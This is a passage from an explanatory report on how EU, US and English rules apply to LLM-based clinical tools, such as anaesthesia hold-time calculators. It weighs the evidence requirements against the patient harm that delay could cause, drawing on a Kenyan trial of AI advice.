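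The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices. Until then, the Medical Device Regulation still applies to dosing products, but their makers don't have to meet the AI Act's specific requirements on oversight.

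### England: a safety case from the supplier and the hospital

The NHS in England has two clinical safety standards for health software, in addition to British device law. DCB0129 applies to the supplier and DCB0160 to the organisation that puts the software into use. Each must appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and write a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

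For a hold-time tool, one hazard would be a time that is too short. The hazard log would list the causes (such as an outdated guideline or a misread creatinine result), the possible harm, the controls and the remaining risk. DCB0160 requires the hospital to consider its own setting, which a supplier can't do for it. For example, the control "the pharmacist checks every answer" fails at night if the hospital has no pharmacist on duty then. The hospital also has to reconsider the safety case when the software changes, which is difficult if the supplier doesn't announce model updates.

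The table shows how the three sets of rules would probably apply to three kinds of software. Borderline products need legal advice.

| | General chatbot on a clinician's own account | Hospital hold-time tool | Operating-room alert based on the arterial pressure wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Usually outside device law if the company doesn't offer it for medical use | Can be exempt if the clinician can review its basis | A device, because it analyses a signal and its advice is time-critical |
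| European Union | Usually outside device law, for the same reason | A device, possibly class III; AI Act duties from August 2028 if it uses AI | A device, class IIb or higher; the same AI Act date |
| England | No hospital safety case, because no hospital has deployed it | Safety cases from the supplier and the hospital | Both safety cases, plus device law |

The first column describes the situation that Willson and colleagues tested, where the rules require least. Device law can't easily cover it without also covering every general-purpose product that can answer a medical question. A hospital can do more by telling staff which tools they may use for doses and waiting times, and by giving them a verified calculator that opens at least as quickly as a general-purpose product.

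### Stricter control and the cost of delay

Sivanathan and colleagues argue for requiring more evidence before LLMs act without a clinician. They write about triage, which is deciding how urgently a new patient needs care, but their argument also applies to hold times. One catastrophic miss can outweigh many false alarms, and high average scores can hide a few very dangerous answers. They also point out that clinicians in Kenya didn't reliably catch the harmful advice, so human review isn't sufficient protection.

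Agweyu and colleagues want AI systems to be monitored continuously after they go into use, as new drugs are, but doubt that developers and hospitals will take on the burden unless regulators require it. The 500 undetected short waits in the earlier example support this doubt, because a hospital that wasn't monitoring would have no injuries to prompt it to start.

They also think that unclear rules on which products count as devices discourage companies and health systems from expanding useful ones. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in OECD countries, so many patients see a clinician who has no senior colleague to ask. In the randomised trial, the AI's replies cost about four US cents per patient.

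That trial also gives a rough idea of how much harm delay might cause. Its central estimate was that the AI led to five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The clinics handled 78,366 consultations in three months of 2024. If the estimates applied to all of them, going without the AI would have led to about 390 extra treatment failures, with a range from about 1,000 extra to 80 fewer. It is not yet known whether withholding the tool harms patients, though harm seems more likely than benefit.

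How strictly to control these tools depends on what clinicians would use instead. A clinical officer in Nairobi may have no other source of a second opinion, so even imperfect advice could be an improvement. An anaesthetist with the 2025 guideline and a verified calculator already has a reliable way to get a hold time. Strict control that makes her wait for a better-tested chatbot is easy to justify, because an untested one would save her only a minute or two per patient and risks a spinal bleed.
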